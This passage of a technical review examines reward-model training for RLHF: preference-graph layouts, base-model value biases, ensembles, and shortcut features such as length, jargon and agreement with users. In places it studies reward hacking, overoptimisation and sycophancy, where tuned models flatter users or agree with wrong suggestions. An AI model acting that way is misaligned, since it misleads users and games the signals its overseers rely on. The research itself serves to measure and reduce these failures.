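| As I · (log M)^(−α) | Either | I (log n)^(−α) | The same |
| More slowly than any power of log M | Large | F(√n) | The same |
| More slowly than any power of log M | Small | F(√(In) / (log n)^ε) | The same |

Trees have the better bound only in the first row, where contexts are diverse and data are scarce, by a factor of (log n)^(1−α) / log log n. With 20,000 comparisons, this factor is about 1.4 at α = 0.5 and approaches 4.3 as α approaches zero. Once α exceeds about 0.64, it falls below 1, which would favour chains. In the second row, chains have the better bound by a factor of (log n)^(2α/(2+α)), or 2.5 at α = 0.5. The bounds omit constants that could outweigh any of these factors.

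The advantage in the first row is also temporary for any given task. In the proof, inductive-bias edges remain the main source of uncertainty as n grows only if I grows roughly as fast as n^α. I is fixed when the task is fixed, so enough new comparisons will move the dataset into the second row.

### What the bounds leave open

All the rates in the table are upper bounds. For each layout, the appendix constructs a path and calculates its variance, which proves that the inference distance is no larger than that variance but not how close to it the distance is. The appendix gives matching upper and lower bounds only for repeated labels on a single pair. The ratio between the tree and chain bounds may therefore differ from the ratio between the actual distances, and a better proof for chains could shrink or reverse the tree's apparent advantage.

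Counting all paths gives a reason to expect that. The chain bound is larger because it includes a cluster crossing at every hop on a route. But random comparisons create many routes between the same two responses. In the electrical picture, the current splits among more routes as it moves away from its source, so crossings in the middle add little to the total resistance. A rough calculation of this kind removes the factor of log n / log log n from the chain bound in the first row, leaving the tree bound no better than the chain bound.

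Mean inference distance also gives equal weight to every possible response, including gibberish that the policy will never produce. Developers care about uncertainty over the responses the policy produces, which the coverage bounds in a later section measure.

### The experiment with trees

Qiu and colleagues tested the tree layout on conversation (HH-RLHF prompts), school mathematics (GSM-8K) and dialogue summarisation (DialogSum). They started from Alpaca-7B for conversation and from fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B for the other two tasks. For each task they built a chain-based and a tree-based dataset of about 20,000 pairs each, with GPT-4 labelling the pairs in place of human annotators. They trained a reward model on each dataset, tuned the starting model against it with PPO, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to held-out prompts.

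| Task | Chain beats starting model | Tree beats starting model | Tree beats chain | Reduction in text to compare with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 72% | 78% | 74% | 26% |
| Mathematics | 57% | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| Summarisation | 58% | 66% | 58% | Under 1% |

On average, the policy trained with tree-based data won 65% of comparisons with the chain-based policy. GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the policies may partly have learned to match its preferences. Accuracy on GSM-8K mathematics test problems, a more objective measure, was 36% for the starting model, 43% with chain-based data and 51% with tree-based data. The chain-based policy also showed clearer signs of overoptimisation over seven epochs of training.

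In a second test on conversation, the researchers sampled between 4 and 512 responses to each training prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the selected responses. With the tree-based reward model, results kept improving as the number of samples grew. With the chain-based model, they hardly changed, which suggests that this model was worse at telling good responses from slightly better ones.

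The same method was used to test trees that included incomplete responses, which stop partway down a branch. Reward models trained only on complete responses gave better results than those trained on datasets in which some pairs contained incomplete ones. The difference is plausibly due to response shift, since the reward model later scores complete answers.

These results support the method as a whole more than the theory behind it, because the two datasets differed in more than layout. When two responses shared an opening, Qiu and colleagues moved it into the context shown to GPT-4, to focus the comparison on the parts that differed. This cut the text to compare by an average of 21% per response. In Xing's model of annotation, extra attention makes each label more informative, so the tree-based labels could have been better even if the layout contributed nothing.

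The results across tasks fit that explanation. Trees had their lowest win rate over chains in summarisation, where they barely reduced the text to compare. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, but labelling the same tree-based pairs with their openings left in place would test the explanation directly.

The two methods also sampled at different temperatures, and a higher temperature produces more varied text. The tree-based method started at 1.4 and lowered the temperature by 0.2 at each level of the tree, but raised it slightly when a branch resembled its sibling. The chain-based method used 1.2 throughout.

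The experiment also differed greatly from the setting of the theory, in which the number of comparisons grows for a single prompt. The trees had two branches at each split and a maximum depth of three, so each prompt had at most eight responses and 28 distinct pairs. The 20,000 comparisons must therefore have covered at least 715 prompts. The theory does not cover any benefit that carried over from one prompt to another.

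### Whether training resembles inference on a graph

The dataset theory assumes that a trained reward model uses the graph about as well as possible. Qiu and colleagues justify this by noting that a violated comparison produces a gradient that pushes the model to satisfy it. After enough training, the model should satisfy the comparisons jointly, as if it had followed the inference paths. But many reward functions can satisfy the same comparisons and differ elsewhere. The network and the training procedure determine which one the model learns.

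InstructGPT's reward model overfit when its comparisons were shuffled. This is evidence that reward model training does not closely match ideal inference, which would reach the same conclusions from the same comparisons in any order. Tree-based datasets could be especially prone to this overfitting, because their responses share text as well as comparisons.

The inductive-bias edges are also hard to observe. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) found that in several reward models, responses with more distant internal representations also tended to have larger reward gaps. This is expected if similar responses receive similar rewards, but a reward model typically calculates its score directly from its final representation, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The models had also already learned from comparisons when they were measured, whereas inductive-bias edges describe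 similarities that exist before that training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that experiments could map the edges, but their own experiment compares only the finished models.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, offer a measure that doesn't require drawing such edges. Their connectivity degree asks how much two reward functions can differ on the responses of interest while agreeing on the training comparisons:

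λ = the smallest value, over all pairs of reward functions f and g, of E[(gap under f − gap under g)²] / Var(f − g)

The numerator averages over the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of f − g among the test responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts, so prompt offsets don't affect it. If f and g agree on every training comparison but disagree about the test responses, λ is zero, and more data of the same kind won't show which function is right. When each item has its own free score, λ reduces to a version of the spectral gap. For a model that learns shared features, λ also depends on how the model generalises from a comparison to similar responses.

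The same work gives a lower bound on the probability that a reward model ranks two responses correctly. The bound rises with λ. It also rises with the true reward gaps, because a small error is less likely to reverse the order of responses whose rewards are far apart. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

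Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for four real preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
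|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest gaps but gave better results than the two datasets that emphasise safety, perhaps because its connectivity was higher. But connectivity only loosely matched accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and was slightly more accurate. UltraFeedback had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test.

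### Choosing which pairs to compare

According to the classical theory, when developers can choose the pairs, it is better to spread comparisons widely. Shah and colleagues calculate how the total squared error in the scores of m items depends on the layout of n comparisons. At best, the error scales as m²/n. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this rate, and so does an expander, a graph in which each item is compared with only a few others but no large group is poorly connected to the rest. They recommend an expander when only a small number of comparisons can be collected, because it needs far fewer distinct pairs.

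A line layout, in which annotators compare each item only with its neighbours, has a worst-case error of at least order m³/n. A barbell layout, in which they compare every pair within each of two groups but only one pair across them, has the same bound. With 100 responses, these layouts could need about 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. A developer who mostly compares short answers with each other and long answers with each other has a layout close to a barbell.

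A star layout, which compares every other item with one central item, also achieves the best rate, but only under the Bradley–Terry model or a similar assumption. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 94% of the time. A weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, implies only that A beats C at least 80% of the time.

*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected graph is no longer enough under this weaker assumption. Suppose the better item always wins with the same probability, however large the gap. Two items that are both better than the centre of a star then beat it equally often, so even unlimited data won't show which of the two is better. Inferences along a path are therefore only as reliable as the assumed link between reward gaps and choices.

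A comparison also provides more information about the gap between two items when that gap is small. Under Bradley–Terry, Han and colleagues' resistance calculation weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. The weight is 0.25 for equal items and 0.045 for items 3 points apart, so comparing equal items provides about five and a half times as much information. But a dataset of only close comparisons can be poorly connected. In simulations where Pukdee and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected responses, connectivity was low at both extremes.

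They also warn against pairs in which the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one. Such pairs may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. They show that drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt is sufficient for that model.

Choosing pairs to maximise connectivity improved accuracy in the simulations when connectivity was the bottleneck, but the method requires knowing the true reward in advance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a more practical approach by Christiano and colleagues, who trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement can reveal where comparisons are missing, but reward models built from the same language model may all make the same mistake there, and their agreement would then hide the gap.

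## What the reward model takes from its base model

More than one reward function will fit a developer's comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between reward functions each kind of data can never reveal. For comparisons, some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as prompt offsets, which add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. Limited data leave a more serious ambiguity about responses unlike those the annotators saw, and the base model strongly influences how training resolves it.

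### How representations fill the gaps

A reward model's score is normally a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal representation of the text:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the representation and w is the list of weights. If training adjusts only w, starting from zero, each comparison moves w along the difference h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l). A new response then gains reward to the extent that its representation points in the same direction as that difference.

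Suppose annotators prefer an answer that is both more polite and more accurate than another. One base model represents politeness twice as strongly as accuracy, so the answers differ by (2, 1) in politeness and accuracy. Training makes w proportional to (2, 1), and politeness then accounts for four fifths of the reward gap. A second base model represents accuracy twice as strongly as politeness, so accuracy accounts for four fifths of its reward gap. If both reward models put the preferred answer 2 points ahead, they have the same loss on this comparison. But given a polite answer with mistakes and a blunt answer without any, the first model scores the polite one 1.2 points higher and the second scores the blunt one 1.2 points higher. Training on more comparisons of the same kind would widen this disagreement.

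Real training usually changes h as well, but it starts from the base model's version. Qiu and colleagues represent the similarities in h as inductive-bias edges.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) isolates the role of the shared weights. It compares an ordinary reward model with one that derives the reward from a language model's own token probabilities, in a simplified setting where every response is a single token. Both models fit the training comparisons perfectly. But in the second model, each token has its own row of output weights, and the row for a token that never appeared as a response is never updated. The ordinary model uses the same w for every response, so training also changes its scores for tokens that no annotator saw.

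### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reward model depends on its base model when everything else stays the same. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

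On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on summaries selected for a high score. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a single sample to 2.88 for the chosen summaries. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and those with a different pretraining seed scored them at 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining run and one fine-tuning run.

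Two reward models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining seeds. Agreement also fell as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from the reference model, especially under a weak KL penalty. These disagreements did not show up in held-out accuracy.

### Values that depend on the base model

Base models from different companies differ by far more than a random seed. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* to see what a reward model has picked up from its base model. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built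 on Google's Gemma 2. Because the method scores every token rather than a sample, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers.

Of two reward models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one scored "LOVE" highest and the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest. Common words also tended to get higher scores, which the researchers suggest may be leakage from pretraining. After they adjusted for how positive each word was, this effect remained significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt. Other oddities probably came from the preference data. Several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, perhaps because such words often appear in rejected responses.

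A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the difference between model families. It tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, on 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The study used psychologists' word lists to identify answers about agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

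As answers to a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, a little below the conventional 0.5 for a medium effect. Llama-based models favoured agency words only relative to Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33), while those of Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words.

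Results from a second set of word lists were less consistent. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was negative. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect something other than approval, such as a general tendency to score those words highly.

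This survey could not show that the base model was responsible, because the reward models also differed in size and training method. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the base models and then trained their own reward models.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

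The first check used the probabilities that the language models assign to each word. Among 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for negative questions. The versions without instruction tuning also showed it, so the difference originates in pretraining.

The second check treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Up to a prompt offset, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is β log(π₂/π₁), and exhaustive token search works on it too. A raw log ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities p and q:

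score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word whose probability rises from 1% to 50% scores about 1.0, while a junk token whose probability rises a thousandfold, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, scores about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

Among the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. Some of that growth may reflect the weighting, since scores are more extreme when a model puts more probability on its most likely word.

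### Training on identical comparisons

For the controlled runs, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

When the two reward models were trained on the Skywork data, the gap between them narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stabilised without closing. The models moved towards each other, as scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based one. The final gap depended mainly on the amount of data, and the source made little difference. Mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, more than the whole Skywork set contains.

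Two results suggest that this figure is not a general threshold:

- **A third base model.** Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B, from Alibaba, favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. Training on Skywork did not narrow the gap, and Qwen-based models still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons.
- **Regularised training.** Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. No experiment has yet separated the effect of this term from that of the base model.

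The controlled runs also used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training small additions to the network instead of all its parameters. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference.

Nearly all this evidence concerns one-word answers to questions about the best or worst thing. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but neither study measured how the biases affect scores for ordinary responses of several paragraphs. The controlled runs used only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The survey of reward models and the probability comparisons included larger models, but they show only that the difference exists at that scale, not how much data would remove it.

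Christian and colleagues did not tune a policy on their reward models either. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed policies through tuning, using two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. They asked each policy what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight it gave to honesty and to kindness. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to affect them more than the dataset or the method did. Every run with a separate reward model used the same one, so the lasting difference came from the policy's own starting model.

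A base model's bias can therefore reach the tuned model through both the reference model and the reward. If the reference model is twice as likely to produce "freedom" as "love" and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.2 points higher, tuning with β = 0.1 makes "freedom" about 15 times as likely as "love". A stronger KL penalty would limit the increase but keep the policy close to a reference model with the same bias.

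### What ensembles can average out

Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, should cancel some of their errors if the models make different mistakes. But each member can have its own prompt offset, which needs correcting before the scores are combined. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 5 points above the others', taking the minimum score will usually ignore that member. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the loss to pull the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

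They then built ensembles of five and used them to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one:

| Selected by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with one pretraining seed and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more cases in which further tuning made the answers worse.

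The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for J members, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

variance = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging separate training runs improves the reward, but an error that every run makes remains in the average.

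Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After tuning on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The reward models in the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, probably because they extrapolated in the same direction once responses were far from the training data.

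Disagreement among ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every member overrates lists by 1 point. The scores would be the same if lists really were 1 point better and no member had made a mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

Mixing model families does not guarantee independent errors either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of models from four families as a reward for solving mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward continued to rise. Both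 experiments used prompted language models that had not been trained on a common set of comparisons. Reward models trained on the same comparisons have an additional source of shared error.

### When the inheritance helps

Developers build reward models from language models because these already have the necessary understanding of text, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out. Without that understanding, a reward model would have to learn from the comparisons alone that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, or that a line of code contains a bug.

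The choice of base model strongly affects a reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. The best scored up to 14% higher on RewardBench than the most common choice, a Llama 3 model of similar size. Earlier training also mattered. A reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, compared with 84.2 for one built on a version fine-tuned on example answers. Most of the gain was in safety and difficult chat comparisons, as accuracy on easy chat comparisons was already 94%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that every instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B tested was a better starting point than the raw model, and that specific skills appeared to carry over to the reward model.

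Developers can't easily keep a base model's useful knowledge and discard its biases, because the same representations supply both. Accuracy benchmarks do little to distinguish the two. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models consistently outperformed their Llama counterparts, and these are the two families whose reward models favoured communion words. A developer who switched from Llama to gain accuracy could therefore also change which values the reward model favours without seeing the change in the benchmark score.

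## Shortcut features: length, format and agreement with the user

If annotators choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, they may like length itself, or the longer answers may be more accurate. A reward model can often fit these comparisons by rewarding either length or accuracy. Length becomes a shortcut feature when the model rewards it even though annotators meant to reward something else. Lists, technical vocabulary and agreement with the user can become shortcut features in the same way.

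### How a shortcut enters the reward

Suppose annotators judge only accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time. If the longer answer is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, it wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of comparisons. What the reward model learns from these comparisons depends on how well it recognises accuracy. The table assumes that data is unlimited and that the reward model's errors in recognising accuracy are independent of length.

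| How often the reward model identifies the more accurate answer | Bonus for apparent accuracy | Bonus for length | Change in the odds of a long answer after tuning with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 | 0 | None |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.30 | × 19 |
| 50% (chance) | 0 | 0.41 | × 58 |

In the last row, length is the only feature the reward model can use. The fitted bonus is the same as in the earlier 60–40 case, and tuning multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.405/0.1) ≈ 58. If the reference model gives the long answer 20% of the time, the tuned policy gives it about 94% of the time.

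The middle row is closer to real reward models. Any language model can represent length easily, but judging accuracy may take expert knowledge, so the reward model gives length some of the weight that should go to accuracy. More comparisons of the same kind would not change these numbers. If the longer answer were more accurate in every pair, the labels could not separate the two features, as in the earlier example of politeness and accuracy.

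Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two sources of reliance on shortcut features in direct preference optimisation, which uses the same logistic loss as reward-model training. A feature may be more common in preferred responses, or it may vary with real quality and receive part of the credit for that quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that balancing the feature between preferred and rejected responses removes only the first source.

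*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when tuning makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. Under light tuning, the policy agrees more often with users' false statements if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. Best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring answer, so it can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest scores.

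### Which shortcuts reward models have

To measure the effect of a shortcut feature, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

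The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred lists too, so the difference was smallest there. For sycophancy, reward models and people chose the flattering version about equally often, yet their choices differed on 40.6% of pairs. Two unrelated judges who each chose it half the time would differ on 50%, so 40.6% indicates only weak agreement on individual pairs. Commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, which matters to developers who use such models in place of annotators.

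Traces of some of these preferences are visible in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons where only one response had the feature, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Even the small preference for jargon could have a large effect. If the reward model scored responses only on jargon, tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a response with jargon by about six. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

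Developers have since tried to remove the best-known biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time, and found that length bias had sometimes reversed. The study compared three kinds of solution to school mathematics problems: wrong solutions, correct solutions of about 170 words, and wordier correct solutions of about 480. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, favoured the wordy solutions. Several newer models penalised them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

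All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and a confident wrong answer usually scored higher than a hedged wrong one. The position of an answer in a list of options also affected its score. Rewards correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

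To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions for which the reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
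| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

### When a feature is part of quality

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is correct, and a longer answer may be better because it covers more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the response's other features. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because it contributes directly to completeness. But it also varies with hedging and flattery, so only part of its association with the labels is legitimate.

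A practical test is to vary a response's length or style while keeping its substance fixed. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to respond to length, provided that extra words alone never put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the preferred response with plainer formatting and wording. If the reward model still scores the rewrite well above the rejected response, the original's length or layout did no harm.

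The distinction affects what a developer can do about an overcorrection. If the feature is irrelevant and the penalty is just too strong, a weaker penalty fixes the problem. If the penalty removes something that contributes to quality, changing its strength generally won't recover what was lost. Lamparth and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by applying the correction at several strengths and measuring the true quality of the tuned policy each time.

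### Penalising or removing a feature

The most direct fix is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for every token. Lamparth and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with this penalty, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. They ran four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%. Tuning without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy at its original level.

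Huang and colleagues' calibration method instead estimates how reward rises with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But that figure pools responses to different prompts. Within individual prompts, the correction made the four strongest reward models favour shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger in size than the original one. A pooled correlation includes prompt offsets, such as high scores for every answer to a question that needs a long one. These offsets don't affect tuning, so a correction based on the pooled trend can be wrong for the choices the policy makes. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

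Fein and colleagues removed features from reward models' internal representations. They averaged the representations of responses with a feature, subtracted the average for responses without it, and deleted the resulting direction before the final layer calculated the score. When the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 responses, this reduced the average correlation between reward and length within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. It also improved a length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The statistical test ruled out only losses of 5 points or more, and 5 points is about the spread among the five leading models on that benchmark.

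Removing a direction also removes any useful information it contains. Removing the confidence direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B raised the correlation between its preferred confidence level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which was better calibrated initially, the same removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. For sycophancy, the researchers found no way to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or accepting some other loss.

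*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), handles several shortcuts at once during training. Their loss accounts for how much the two responses differ in each listed feature and penalises correlation between the features and rewards. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data, but developers have to know which shortcuts to list. The correlation penalty is also calculated across different prompts in each training batch, so prompt offsets could distort it as they do Huang's correction.

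### Changing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs by taking comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, adding the feature to the rejected response, and keeping the original preference label. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. The largest improvements were for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), while the improvement for length was only 3.4 points.

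Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Those two biases were already no stronger than people's own preferences, so the extra pairs overcorrected them. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the added feature is always in the rejected response. In the example where length is the reward model's only input, adding one such pair for every two ordinary comparisons would turn the bonus of 0.41 into a penalty of the same size.

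Liu and colleagues use rewritten responses only to weight the original comparisons. If neutralising the style of the preferred response changes the reward gap a lot, that comparison gets less weight, down to a minimum of a tenth. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to the better answer, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's gain only brought it from below chance up to chance.

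The weights need to be updated as the reward model changes. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Repeated scoring adds computation, and the results depend on the rewrites preserving the content. The method rewrites only preferred responses, so it can miss shortcuts in rejected ones.

Training on ties aims for indifference to the feature. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a surface feature, with the winner chosen at random. If the reward model scores them m points apart, the average loss is

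loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. Ties therefore pull the bonus towards zero without pushing it past zero. In the length-only example, one tie per ordinary comparison lowers the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 55%, and tuning with β = 0.1 then multiplies its odds by about 7 instead of 58. Three ties per comparison bring the factor down to 2.7.

Moya and colleagues show that some ties are much more useful than others. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so they selected the ties with the largest score gaps. They tested this by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation. In one task, the model recommended hotels from profiles that included irrelevant details, such as the building's age, which were associated with better hotels in the training data and worse ones in the test data. Accuracy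 was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where safer answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

Ties were easy to construct in these tasks because the researchers could swap the irrelevant hotel details or delete the emojis. For length or agreement in ordinary conversation, someone has to establish that two different answers are equally good. If longer answers are often better, treating them as tied with shorter ones under-rewards the longer ones. The language-model tests also tuned the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

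### Separating causes from shortcuts

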